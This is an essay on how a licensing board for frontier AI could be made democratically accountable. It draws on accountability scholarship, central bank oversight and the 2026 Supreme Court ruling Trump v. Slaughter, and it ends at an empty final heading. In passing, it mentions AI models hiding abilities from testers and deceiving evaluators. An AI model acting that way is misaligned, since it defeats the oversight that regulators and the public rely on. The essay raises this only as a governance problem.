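Suppose 30% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. Three similar experts guess 10%, 12% and 14%. Their average, 12%, is 18 points too low. Three people with very different backgrounds guess 5%, 35% and 65%. Their individual guesses are worse on average, with a mean squared error of 625 against the experts' 327. But their guesses have a variance of 600, compared with less than 3 for the experts, so most of their errors cancel out. Their average, 35%, is only 5 points too high.

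The formula holds for any group, but it guarantees only that the group's average will be at least as accurate as its typical member, not that a crowd of beginners will beat a panel of experts. If all three of the varied group had guessed between 60% and 70%, there would have been little to cancel. Landemore accepts that shared prejudices make a majority's decisions worse, and she assumes that voters have at least some grasp of the question. That assumption is doubtful for parts of AI safety, because few people outside the field can predict whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers.

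An older argument for large numbers has a similar weakness. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely than not to pick the right one of two options, the majority of a large enough group is almost sure to be right. Estlund gives the example of 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time and calls their majority almost certain to be correct, but the chance is only about 73% if they err independently. With 10,000 people it rises to about 98%. But if each person is right only 49% of the time, the majority of those 10,000 will be right about 2% of the time. Estlund doubts that anyone can assume voters are right more than half the time. Their errors are also not independent if most of them got their picture of AI from the same films or advertising campaign.

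*Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016) also challenges Landemore's heavy reliance on Hong and Page. Even if their results hold, they may support the case for a better board more than the case for a bigger electorate. The benefits of diversity can appear in a group of three, so Congress could capture some of them by giving seats to a nurse, a network engineer and a trade unionist as well as to AI researchers. Lafont makes the related objection that if citizens matter only for what they know, a representative sample is enough and everybody else is superfluous. She would instead include all citizens because the law will be enforced against them.

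### Facts and values in a single release decision

Christiano suggests that citizens set the aims of government and legislators, helped by experts, devise the means. As the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017) describes his view, ordinary citizens are competent to choose the aims but would have to master economics, sociology and political science to know how best to achieve them. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of epistemic labor in democracy*, calls this arrangement "reliability democracy" because it depends on mechanisms that make the use of expertise reliable.

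Dividing aims from means can even increase the power of ordinary people. Christiano argues that direct democracy would spread control more equally but would make decisions so badly that everyone would have less control over society. By the same logic, citizens would have more control over AI if a board carried out their aims better than politicians could. This argument depends on whether aims and means can be kept separate.

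Suppose a company asks the licensing board to approve a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anyone could use it to repair the flaws or to exploit them. Testers estimate that a general release would prevent 40 serious break-ins a year at banks and large firms, which repair flaws within days, but cause 10 a year at small hospitals, which take months.

Experts should have the main say on questions of fact, such as how many flaws the model finds and how long hospitals take to repair them. There would be 30 fewer break-ins in total, but whether it is acceptable to protect banks at the expense of patients is a question of value, and knowing how the model works doesn't help to answer it.

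Other questions look factual but contain a value judgement. The testers' figure of 10 might be the middle of a range from 2 to 45. If the board uses the middle figure, it will conclude that releasing the model reduces break-ins. If it wants to be nearly sure of not making things worse, it has to use 45, and it will conclude that release increases them. How much certainty to demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so a tester who reports only the middle figure has already made part of the decision. The testers also chose to count break-ins. If they had asked instead whether a government might use the model to read its critics' messages, the board would have been discussing a different danger.

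Christiano's scheme could handle some of this. If Congress had told the board to protect essential services first, the board might give hospitals six months to use the model before anyone else could have it. But legislators may not think of that instruction until the testers discover the problem, because people often work out what they want only after they learn their options. Experts would therefore have to report the full range of their estimates and the choices open to the government, and elected officials would sometimes have to clarify the aim in the middle of a case. That would delay releases and expose the officials to the pressure that made Congress want a board. But if the board simply inferred the aim, it would be hard to say that citizens had chosen it.

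### When experts disagree

Deference to experts is easiest to justify when nearly all of them agree, because any competent appointee would then give much the same advice. Specialists in frontier AI disagree even about whether AGI has arrived.

Suppose half of all qualified specialists put the chance that a new model causes a disaster at 0.1%, and the other half put it at 10%. A president who wants the model released can fill vacancies on the board from the first half, while one who wants to stop it can choose from the second. Both can truthfully say they appointed leading experts. The experts' knowledge then does little to settle the policy, because the outcome depends on which of them the president picked. Both halves have similar credentials, so most citizens cannot tell which is right.

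By the formula above, disagreement can make the average estimate more accurate, provided that the errors fall on both sides of the truth. The board therefore has reason to collect and publish estimates from both camps rather than trust any one specialist. But in the example the average is about 5%, which neither camp believes. The board would learn more by finding out why the camps differ and which tests might change their minds.

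Pooling experts' judgments works only for questions of fact. Like the Federal Reserve members Blinder described, two specialists who agree on a model's risk may still vote differently on its release, and averaging their votes would not reveal the correct trade-off. If a board published its members' risk estimates separately from their votes, the public could at least see whether they disagreed about the risk or about the trade-off.

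### Could ordinary citizens judge these questions?

The evidence on voters in ordinary elections isn't encouraging. Brennan cites studies by Andrew Healy, which found that American voters punish incumbents for bad weather, and work by Scott Althaus, who estimated statistically what the public would want if fully informed and found that its preferences would differ systematically. Estlund replies that parents also do badly on quizzes about raising healthy children, but that this doesn't mean they make bad decisions as parents.

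Voters also have little reason to study a subject when one vote hardly matters. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls change that by choosing a random sample of people and giving them time, information and a chance to question experts. Landemore cites the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls as evidence that discussion can make people's opinions considerably better informed. Canadian assemblies on electoral reform took on a harder task, and Lafont describes how organisers had to teach randomly chosen citizens about voting systems over a year or more. She accepts that participants in such forums tend to behave responsibly.

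Electoral systems are technical, but they change slowly, and other countries have tried most of the alternatives. An assembly on frontier AI would have to learn about a subject that changes faster and has less history. It would probably be poor at judging whether a model had deceived its testers. It would be better suited to choosing between banks and hospitals, which requires a clear account of the facts but no ability to train a neural network. Members could also ask why the testers had counted break-ins and ignored surveillance, which specialists who always use the same tests may have stopped asking.

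Lafont objects to giving such an assembly the final decision. Participants often change their minds drastically as they learn, so there is no particular reason to expect their verdict to match the views of people who did not take part. If the verdict has to match those views, the assembly is no better than a commission, and without that requirement a few experts could do the work faster and more cheaply. She adds that the good behaviour has been observed mostly in assemblies that only gave advice, and that participants might act differently if they had real power and nobody could hold them to account.

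Her objection is weaker against an advisory assembly. The law could require the licensing board to put major value questions to the assembly, publish the assembly's reasons and explain any departure from them. Congress could then use those reasons when it revised the board's instructions, but members of Congress would still have to persuade the millions of voters who had not spent months hearing the evidence.

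## Whom would an insulated board answer to, if no one can direct it?

An advisory citizens' assembly could make the licensing board explain its decisions but could not make it change them. Much of the dispute over insulated bodies is about whether explanation is enough. Critics call such bodies unaccountable, while defenders reply that they publish reports, testify to legislators and defend their decisions in court. Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by accountability. It can mean answerability, which is a duty to explain and justify decisions to someone entitled to question and judge them, or controllability, which is a superior's ability to direct a body's decisions or replace the people who make them. Insulation removes most of the controllability, but a legislature can still make an insulated board answerable.

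### What counts as holding someone to account?

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional association or a journalist. Many later writers use this definition.

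Suppose the licensing board approves a model, and a month later criminals use it to shut down a port. If the board merely posts a statement, it has not been accountable in Bovens's sense, because nobody can question it. The commissioners come closer to being accountable if they have to tell a Senate committee why they discounted a failed test. They must also face possible consequences, though these need not include dismissal. Bovens counts informal consequences, such as a damaged career or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the body that questions them may impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

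This rules out some practices that organisations call accountability. Publishing documents gives a forum material to examine but doesn't create a forum. Consulting the public before a decision may improve it but doesn't require anyone to justify it afterwards.

Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, uses the word more broadly and distinguishes five meanings. For the licensing board, these would roughly be transparency (publishing its test results), liability (suffering for its misconduct), controllability (obeying elected officials), responsibility (following its statute) and responsiveness (giving the public what it wants). They can easily conflict. If most voters want a pause but the statute says that any model passing the tests gets a licence, the board can't be both responsible and responsive. Bovens objects that nobody can measure such different things on one scale, and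 that transparency is only a means to accountability.

Koppell calls the trouble caused by these competing expectations "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case is ICANN, the private non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. *ICANN Inc* (Mueller, 2009) argues that a private corporation normally answers to its members or shareholders, to customers who can go elsewhere, and to courts or regulators, but that ICANN answered to none of these. ICANN had responded to complaints by giving the public more opportunities to comment and take part.

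In the Technology Policy Institute's *ICANN Chair Responds to TPI’s ICANN Accountability Concerns*, the interviewer objected that most of ICANN's accountability procedures were internal policies that it could change by itself, and that its board answered to no outside body. The chair replied that people had worked enormously hard to make ICANN transparent and accountable without government or United Nations control, and that its supporting organisations made the policies while the board oversaw the process.

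In 2016, when the US government gave up its remaining role in overseeing ICANN, new bylaws let the groups in ICANN's community reject its budgets and remove its directors. Opponents of insulation can fairly point out that consultation alone had not been enough. But the community, not a president, received the power to remove directors, so that power need not belong to a single politician. The case also suggests that Congress should write into the statute the licensing board's duties to explain itself, so that the board cannot change them.

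### Can a body be accountable without being controlled?

Madalina Busuioc, who studied the European Union's agencies, thinks an agency can be independent and still fully accountable. *Accountability, Control and Independence* (2009) sorts control by when it happens. Legislators exercise control beforehand when they write an agency's mandate. A superior exercises ongoing control by steering the agency while it makes decisions. Accountability comes afterwards, when the agency explains what it did and others judge it. Of these, only ongoing control conflicts with independence.

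One of Busuioc's interviews gives an example of ongoing control. A member of an agency's management board told her that the European Commission could let the agency make a decision and then ask how it would manage without any money. She argues that when a superior steers an agency this way, the agency's own accountability matters less because it has little discretion to abuse. So if a president privately told the licensing board to approve a model, legislators who questioned the commissioners at a hearing would be questioning people who hadn't made the decision.

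Judges are a more familiar example of officials who answer for their work without taking orders. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, contrast agents, who should do what their principal wants, with trustees, who should use their own discretion to perform the duties of an office. A judge has a duty to resist the people who appointed her when their wishes conflict with the law. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that she had the power to make it and that it served the purposes for which she was given that power. A commissioner could use this defence for almost any vote if her mandate were as vague as keeping AGI "reasonably safe".

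Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, warns that people often inflate the idea of accountability to suit their theories, and that some demands for more of it can harm democracy. His warning applies to anyone who defines an accountable official as one whom an elected superior can dismiss at will. Some constitutional arguments about the presidency come close to adopting this definition, which makes every independent body unaccountable by definition and leaves nothing to investigate.

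But Busuioc's distinction between accountability and control is harder to apply to dismissal. Dismissal looks like accountability because it comes after a decision. Yet officials who know they can lose their jobs at any time will guess what the president wants and do it in advance, so the same power is also a form of ongoing control. For-cause removal is meant to separate the two by protecting a commissioner who reads the test results carefully and votes the wrong way. People who find an insulated board undemocratic think she should sometimes lose her seat for that vote.

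### Is explanation without dismissal an empty ritual?

Hearings only give the appearance of accountability if nothing ever follows from them. Commissioners could listen politely to angry senators, promise to consider their objections, and carry on as before.

Zumofen (2016) recounts an earlier debate over this question in *Public accountability*. In 1940, the political scientist Carl Friedrich argued that professional standards and technical skill would keep officials responsible, with equally competent colleagues checking their work. Herman Finer replied in 1941 that officials could not decide for themselves what the public interest was, and that only outside checks by legislators would prevent corruption. Friedrich's answer is particularly risky for an AGI board, because many of the colleagues competent to check its work are employed by the companies it regulates.

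Finer's legislators can fail as well. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes parliaments with strong formal powers that are "paper tigers" because they are unwilling or unable to monitor anyone. It also points out that one stage of accountability can happen without the others. An official may give a long explanation that nobody debates, or face a fierce debate that has no consequences.

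Central banks are a test case, because legislators regularly question their heads but cannot dismiss them over interest rates. The chair of the Federal Reserve reports to committees of both houses of Congress twice a year. The president of the European Central Bank appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. The governor of the Bank of England appears before the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons and must also write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its 2% target.

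In 2022 all three had a great deal to explain. Inflation peaked at 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain. None of them lost their jobs. Their banks all raised interest rates sharply, but their mandates required that anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the questioning made any difference. In May 2022, with American inflation above 8%, the Senate confirmed Jerome Powell for a second term as chair by 80 votes to 19. Most senators chose not to use the serious penalty they had available, perhaps because they accepted his explanation, or perhaps because they feared how markets would react if they rejected him.

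Questioning has had a more visible effect on personal conduct. In 2017 Charlotte Hogg, a new deputy governor of the Bank of England, admitted failing to declare her brother's senior job at Barclays, which the Bank supervises. The Treasury Committee had no power to dismiss her, but she resigned on the day it published a critical report. Her case was easy to judge because she had broken a clear rule. The same would be true of a commissioner who hid a failed safety test. A commissioner who honestly accepted more risk than the public wanted would be harder to judge, more like the central bankers of 2022.

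A hearing also carries more weight if legislators can act on it later. Congress can change the Federal Reserve's powers by ordinary legislation, whereas changing the European Central Bank's basic mandate requires the member states to agree on a new treaty. Congress could also change the powers of a licensing board created by statute, which gives the board's members some reason to take a senator's complaint seriously. However, the Federal Reserve's chair needs a new appointment every four years, while Lumiere's commission would choose its own chair. Letting the president and Senate choose the chair would give them a regular occasion to judge the board's record without exposing the other members to dismissal.

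The threat of dismissal also has a weakness as a way to give voters control. A voter who dislikes the president's AI policy has one vote to judge both that policy and everything else the president has done. Events the president had no part in may also affect her vote. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* cites research by Healy, Malhotra and Mo, who found that the incumbent party gained slightly when a local college football team won in the ten days before an election. If presidents could dismiss commissioners at will, they would have firm control over the board, but voters' control would depend on how much AI mattered to them on election day.

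### Who could question the licensing board?

The board would face several forums, with different strengths.

| Forum | What it could see | Could it understand the material? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committees | Documents they can subpoena, including secret files if members and staff have clearance | Only with technical staff | Embarrass the board, oppose nominees, propose new laws |
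| Auditors | Accounts and procedures, and test files if the law allows | Spending, yes; model tests, only with specialists | Report failures to Congress |
| Inspector general | Most internal records | Misconduct, yes; technical judgement, less well | Investigate and refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Courts | The record of a challenged decision | The law, yes; the science, with difficulty | Set aside an unlawful decision |
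| The press | Published or leaked material | Sometimes | Damage reputations and prompt others to act |
| Peer bodies, such as foreign testing institutes | Test results that the board shares | Yes | Criticise the methods or stop cooperating |

The people best able to understand the board's work would have the least power over it. A foreign testing institute might quickly spot a bad experiment, but it couldn't make the board repeat it. A Senate committee could threaten the board's powers without knowing what the experiment was for. Oversight would need both, and the statute could help by letting peer reviewers report directly to Congress.

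Legislators also decide what an auditor may examine. Federal law prevents the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, from examining the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. If Congress copied that rule for AGI, the auditors could check the licensing board's spending but not its reasons for approving a model.

Adding forums creates what Bovens calls a "problem of many eyes", in which each forum applies its own standard. One committee might complain that the board was delaying medicines while another complained that it had approved a model too quickly. The board could then do whatever it liked and cite one committee against the other.

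Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and reputational. Insulation deliberately weakens the hierarchical one, in which superiors control a subordinate's career, and the fiscal one, in which whoever provides the money can withhold it. Market pressure would also be weak, because a company that disliked the board could not apply to a different one. Accountability would have to come mainly from Congress, the courts, peers and the board's concern for its reputation.

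The forums would probably hear more about excessive caution than about carelessness. A company that is denied a licence knows its own file and has lawyers and lobbyists to complain about the decision, while a company that should not have received one has a strong reason to keep quiet. Congress could partly correct this imbalance by requiring outside specialists to re-examine a random fifth of the board's approvals each year.

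Even a well-informed forum may act too late. Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability, which always operates after the fact, from checks and balances, which require someone else to agree before an action can take effect. The threat of a hearing may make commissioners more careful, but a hearing held after a catastrophe cannot undo it. The law could require a second body to consent to irreversible decisions, such as publishing the full workings of a dangerous model. If elected officials made up that body, they would regain part of the control that insulation took from them.

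### How can a forum judge what it may not read?

If a safety test finds a way to make a biological weapon, nobody should publish the results. Companies will also want to keep their training methods secret. So a committee investigating a bad decision might receive a report in which the pages showing where the testers disagreed are blacked out.

Congress could let a small group of members and cleared staff read everything, as it does with its intelligence committees. The public would then have to trust perhaps thirty legislators who could not explain why they were satisfied. Delayed publication works well for central banks. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, which historians value. But companies would probably have replaced a frontier model several times within five years of the board approving it.

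It would be better for the board to publish votes and reasons immediately, removing only the details that someone outside the board judges dangerous. Each commissioner should sign her own reasons. Bovens points out that outsiders often cannot tell who in an organisation is responsible for a decision, which he calls the problem of many hands. With signed reasons, a committee could at least ask the right commissioner why she had accepted a doubtful result from the staff.

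An operating board would be harder to question. It could have its AI system produce a thousand pages of justification for every decision, and a committee might have no comparable system to check them. The committee would need its own testers and its own access to the system's records, because if the board supplied both, it would be helping to assess its own work.

### How long would voters wait for a different board?

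Voters who reject all these explanations can elect a president who will appoint different commissioners. But only one seat opens every two years, so that president fills two of the seven seats in a first term and doesn't appoint a majority until the seventh or eighth year.

That wait assumes the whole board opposes the president. If the board is split four to three against the president, replacing one opponent is enough. If members leave in random order, the chance that the first to leave is an opponent is 4 in 7, and the chance that at least one of the first two is an opponent is 6 in 7. Against a five-to-two majority, the president needs the first two departing members to both be opponents, which has a just under even chance of happening. Two vacancies are not enough against six or seven opponents. Early resignations would shorten the wait, and they are common at the Federal Reserve, whose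 governors also have fourteen-year terms. An election could therefore change the majority on a closely divided board fairly soon, but could take years to affect a united one.

AI systems change much faster than this. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If that continued, the length would grow about fifty-fold between one vacancy and the next, from half an hour to roughly 26 hours. The trend is too uncertain to project to a fourth vacancy, and METR says that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours. But even a much slower trend would leave a new majority regulating very different systems from those that voters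 had in mind when they elected the president.

Ordinary elections are also slow by this measure, since four years would contain more than eleven such doublings. But a president who could dismiss commissioners could react between elections, and Congress could change the law at any time if its members agreed. Shorter terms would let elections change the board sooner without allowing dismissal. If the seven members served seven years each, one seat would open every year, and every president would appoint a fourth member during the fourth year in office. A single presidential election could then give the winner a majority on the board, which long staggered terms are meant to prevent.

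## Does accountability require that the president can dismiss the board?

Shorter terms would let voters change the licensing board sooner, but a president still could not dismiss a commissioner over policy. According to the influential unitary executive theory, that alone makes a board unaccountable. The theory holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices applied the theory to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and their opinion would probably not allow the licensing board's protection from dismissal.

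The theory combines a reading of the Constitution with a claim about democracy:

1. The Constitution vests the executive power in one president.
2. The president cannot carry out the laws alone, so subordinates use that power on the president's behalf.
3. Subordinates answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them.
4. The president answers to the whole nation, and no other official does.
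5. So a subordinate whom the president cannot dismiss wields public power without answering to the public.

In 1789 James Madison called this a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president and from the president to the community. The first two steps of the argument concern American law. The claims that only dismissal makes officials answer to a president, and that only a president answers to the nation, would matter in any country with an elected president. These claims could be false even if the Court has read the Constitution correctly.

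### From Hamilton to *Seila Law*

The democratic part of the theory comes from Alexander Hamilton. In Federalist No. 70, a 1788 essay written to urge the states to ratify the Constitution, he argued that putting several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can blame the others. Voters know whom to punish when there is a single president.

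The Constitution doesn't say who may dismiss officials, so the First Congress had to consider the question when it created the first departments. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to each dismissal, and others thought Congress could choose the rule. Madison thought the power already belonged to the president. Congress replaced wording that seemed to grant the power with a clause that assumed the president had it. This episode is known as the Decision of 1789.

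In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster, although a statute required the Senate's consent. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, wrote that presidents must be able to remove people for whom they can no longer be responsible. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court ruled unanimously that Congress could forbid dismissals like Franklin Roosevelt's removal of William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, because the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive.

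*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended protection from dismissal to an independent counsel who investigated high officials. The justices asked whether the protection interfered with the president's duties, rather than how to label the counsel's work. Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, said that they had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles". His side later gained a majority. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), the Court rejected a double layer of protection, in which an accounting board's members could be dismissed only for cause, and only by officials whom the president could not freely dismiss. *Seila Law* (2020) ended for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Both decisions left the protection of commissions like the FTC in place for the time being.

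### What the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Donald Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously. In March 2025, he dismissed her and the commission's only other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three.

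Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when an agency executes a mandate from Congress against private parties, it exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". He identified three such powers at the FTC, and the licensing board would have an equivalent of each.

| Power | At the FTC | At the licensing board |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding rules | Deciding how websites must obtain parental consent before collecting children's data | Setting the tests that a frontier model must pass |
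| Deciding cases in-house | Ordering a company to change its conduct, with financial penalties if it refuses | Refusing a named developer a licence, or halting its training run |
| Suing in court | Winning a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025 | Asking a judge to enforce a halt or impose a fine |

Even if the Justice Department handled the board's lawsuits, the board would still have the other two powers. Lumiere's draft would let the president dismiss commissioners only on three grounds, the same restriction that the Court struck down. The president could therefore dismiss all seven members at will unless the board qualified for an exception, such as the one the Court recognised for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* on the same day.

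The board could survive even if the Supreme Court struck down its protection from dismissal. When the Court has found a removal limit unconstitutional, it has usually struck out the limit and left the rest of the law in force. Congress could therefore create a powerful board that it expected to be independent, and end up giving the president control of all the board's powers. Congress could prevent this by providing that the licensing powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection, but then a single ruling could leave frontier AI with no regulator.

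Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, worried about this transfer of power. Congress gave independent agencies broad authority to write rules and decide disputes, perhaps because no president could control them, but now the president can. He imagined a business that is out of favour with the White House. It escapes an investigation by one agency, but then another outlaws one of its established practices. Congress would find it hard to take the powers back, because a president is likely to veto the attempt. It delegated them by simple majorities, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

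### Does insulation just give the power to Congress?

Roberts denied that protecting an agency from the president takes it out of politics. He thought it often makes the agency more dependent on Congress. He quoted *Presidential Administration*, a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a law professor, wrote that insulating administration from the president "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority over the insulated activities". Gorsuch cited the same article for the view that faith in neutral experts running the FTC soon came to look "quaint".

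Kagan, now a justice, joined the dissent. Her vote is compatible with the passage that Roberts quoted, because someone can believe that Congress gains influence from insulating an agency and also that the Constitution lets Congress do so. In *Seila Law* she had pointed out that an agency's responsiveness to the president depends on many things besides dismissal. For example, presidents often name an agency's chair and can influence its policies through the budget.

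If insulation makes an agency depend on Congress, the democratic objection is weaker, because voters elect Congress too and the agency would still answer to people they could remove. But the licensing board would have its own funding and fourteen-year terms, which would make it hard for either Congress or the president to influence. Roberts's argument therefore describes the FTC better than the licensing board, which is more open to the complaint that it would depend on nobody.

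### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, began by noting that the only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. English parliaments often limited the Crown's freedom to dismiss officials, so "executive power" need not have included an unlimited right to dismiss them. Hamilton wanted a single president, but he wrote in Federalist No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. The majority replied that he may have meant "replace" and that he later described removal as part of the executive power.

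The two sides also disagree about what Congress decided in 1789. Sotomayor says it decided only that the Senate could not veto dismissals, because no version of the bill raised the question of whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. Roberts thought the two questions were the same. He argued that if removal is part of the president's constitutional power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons. Both cite the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who argued with Aditya Bamzai in 2023 that the First Congress endorsed a constitutional power of removal, but had concluded in 2006 that it did not deny Congress the authority to modify that power. There is strong evidence that Congress rejected a Senate veto, but weaker evidence that it gave up any right to set grounds for dismissal, since nobody had to vote on that.

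Early practice is no clearer. In 1790 Congress created a five-member commission to manage the national debt and included the chief justice and the vice president, neither of whom the president could dismiss from those offices. Roberts answered that the president could still have removed them from the commission, but Sotomayor found no evidence that any president had done so. Later practice favours Sotomayor, since Congress gave for-cause protection to the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 and to dozens of bodies afterwards, and more than a dozen presidents accepted this. The majority did not think that repetition could make a practice constitutional.

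Sotomayor then turned to reliance, the harm that changing an established rule does to people who have planned around it. Within weeks of *Humphrey's*, the House added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, expressly to use that decision. She called the ruling a "bait and switch", because Congress had given these agencies their powers on terms the Court had approved. Other safeguards also lose much of their force without protection from dismissal. The law still limits any party to three of the FTC's five seats, but a president can defeat the limit's purpose by dismissing every member of the other party and leaving the seats empty. This is a strong argument about existing agencies, but it would not help an AGI board, because Congress would be creating the board knowing about the ruling.

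Her most serious charge was that the ruling puts the president above the law. The Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and she thought the majority had turned that duty into permission to defy them. She also wrote that the majority had given the president a power that even the English Crown lacked. Roberts replied that the president is not all-powerful, and cited the decision that made Richard Nixon hand over the Watergate tapes. On his view, a statute that takes away a constitutional power was never valid, so a president who ignores it breaks no law.

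Whether the charge is fair therefore depends largely on who is right about the Constitution. But it also has a practical side, because a president who can dismiss officials at will doesn't have to give a reason. Suppose a commissioner is about to refuse a licence to a company run by one of the president's friends. Under the old rule, the president would have had to allege neglect or misconduct to dismiss her, and she could have contested that in court. Under the new rule, the president can dismiss her with a one-line letter, and the public may never learn why.

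Sotomayor accepted that responsiveness to the president is valuable, but said that stability and impartiality are too. She wanted Congress and the president to decide how to balance these values, since voters can hold both branches accountable for the result.

### Can one vote every four years discipline an AI decision?

If the president can dismiss the board, voters control it only through an election that also covers every other issue, and the winner can be on the unpopular side of all of them. Suppose five people choose between two candidates based on AI, taxes and immigration, and each votes for the candidate they prefer on at least two of the three. Two voters prefer the losing candidate on all three issues. The other three each prefer the winner on two issues and the loser on one, and that one issue is different for each of them. The winner gets three of the five votes, but three of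 the five voters prefer the loser's position on each issue.

| Voter | AI | Taxes | Immigration | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | President | President | Challenger | President |
| B | President | Challenger | President | President |
| C | Challenger | President | President | President |
| D | Challenger | Challenger | Challenger | Challenger |
| E | Challenger | Challenger | Challenger | Challenger |
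| **Majority** | **Challenger, 3–2** | **Challenger, 3–2** | **Challenger, 3–2** | **President, 3–2** |

A president can win an election even when, on each issue, including AI, most voters prefer the challenger. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real elections may seldom fit this pattern exactly, but a president who claims a mandate for an AI policy needs better evidence than the election result. An insulated board has no better claim to a mandate, since nobody voted for its members.

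Voters also punish visible failures more reliably than hidden risks. Like a careless board, a president who tolerates too much danger will probably get through a term without a catastrophe, and can then campaign on a record of fast growth.

Hamilton's argument is persuasive, though, once something goes wrong. Suppose the board licenses a model that later disables hospital computers across the country. If the law protects the board's members from dismissal, the president can say that the law prevented their removal, the members can say that they followed the statute, and Congress can say that it left the decision to experts. If the president could have dismissed them, voters can clearly blame the president. This is true even if the president never dismisses anyone, as long as everybody knows that it was possible. A president can still obscure who is responsible by dismissing a member as a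 scapegoat, but would then have to defend the choice of a replacement.

### Does a second-term president answer to anyone?

Roberts wrote that when officials exercise power badly, the people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". But since 1951, the Twenty-second Amendment has prevented anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump had already been elected twice when he dismissed Slaughter, so voters could not reject him at another election.

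Weaker pressures remain on second-term presidents, who may care about their legacy or want a chosen successor to win. Congress can also investigate, withhold money or impeach, though removing a president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Voters can strengthen those checks at the midterms, as they may have done in November 2026 by giving Democrats control of the next Congress. But a Congress that can check the president in these ways could also question an insulated board.

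The better democratic argument for dismissal is that it can help voters change a policy by electing a new president, even when they can no longer punish the president who made it. Suppose a candidate wins in 2028 after promising strict limits on frontier AI, and inherits a board whose members all oppose those limits. If the new president can dismiss the members, they cannot obstruct the policy for long, although their replacements need the Senate's approval. Without that power, the president has to wait for vacancies.

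The benefit depends on presidents wanting what their voters want. Trump was already resisting public demands for more caution on AI, and the power to dismiss the board would have helped him. In September 2026, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. The ruling only partly supports that view, since Roberts insisted that other limits on presidents still apply. He also noted that everyone at the Constitutional Convention knew George Washington would be the first president. Pierce Butler, a delegate, said that they had shaped the office's powers around their opinion of Washington's virtue. A removal rule for an AGI board would have to work under unknown future presidents, including any who might want to use AGI against their opponents.

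### Is Congress less democratic than the president?

Every American voter can help choose the president, whereas each member of Congress answers to one state or district. Presidents therefore have a reason to consider harms that a senator from a state full of data centres might ignore. But the Electoral College, which counts votes state by state, gave the presidency to the candidate with fewer popular votes in 2000 and 2016. It also encourages candidates to focus on the few states either party might win.

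Congress represents voters unequally, since California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming and the same number of senators. But Congress includes members elected by people who voted against the president, and those members can object publicly before a bill passes. The president can make executive decisions without giving those voters any say.

When Congress passes a removal limit, the president usually signs it, as Wilson signed the FTC's in 1914. The conflict in *Slaughter* was therefore between an elected president in 2025 and the elected officials of an earlier generation. Someone who believes that living voters should decide has a reason to side with the president, since nobody alive today voted for the Congress of 1914. But later Congresses had the power to repeal the protection and either chose not to or lacked the votes.

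The ruling is much harder for voters to reverse than the statute was. Unless the Court changes its mind, they would have to amend the Constitution, which takes the approval of 38 states. Common Dreams' *The Supreme Court's 2026 Term Was a Power Grab in Legal Garb* (2026) complains that nine unelected officials are now redesigning the government, and warns that the decision could make it considerably harder to insulate an AI regulator. It is odd for judges with life tenure to say that whoever holds public power must be dismissible. Their defenders can point out that the Constitution protects judges and doesn't mention commissioners, but this legal answer doesn't show that accountability requires dismissal.

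### How much did the ruling change?

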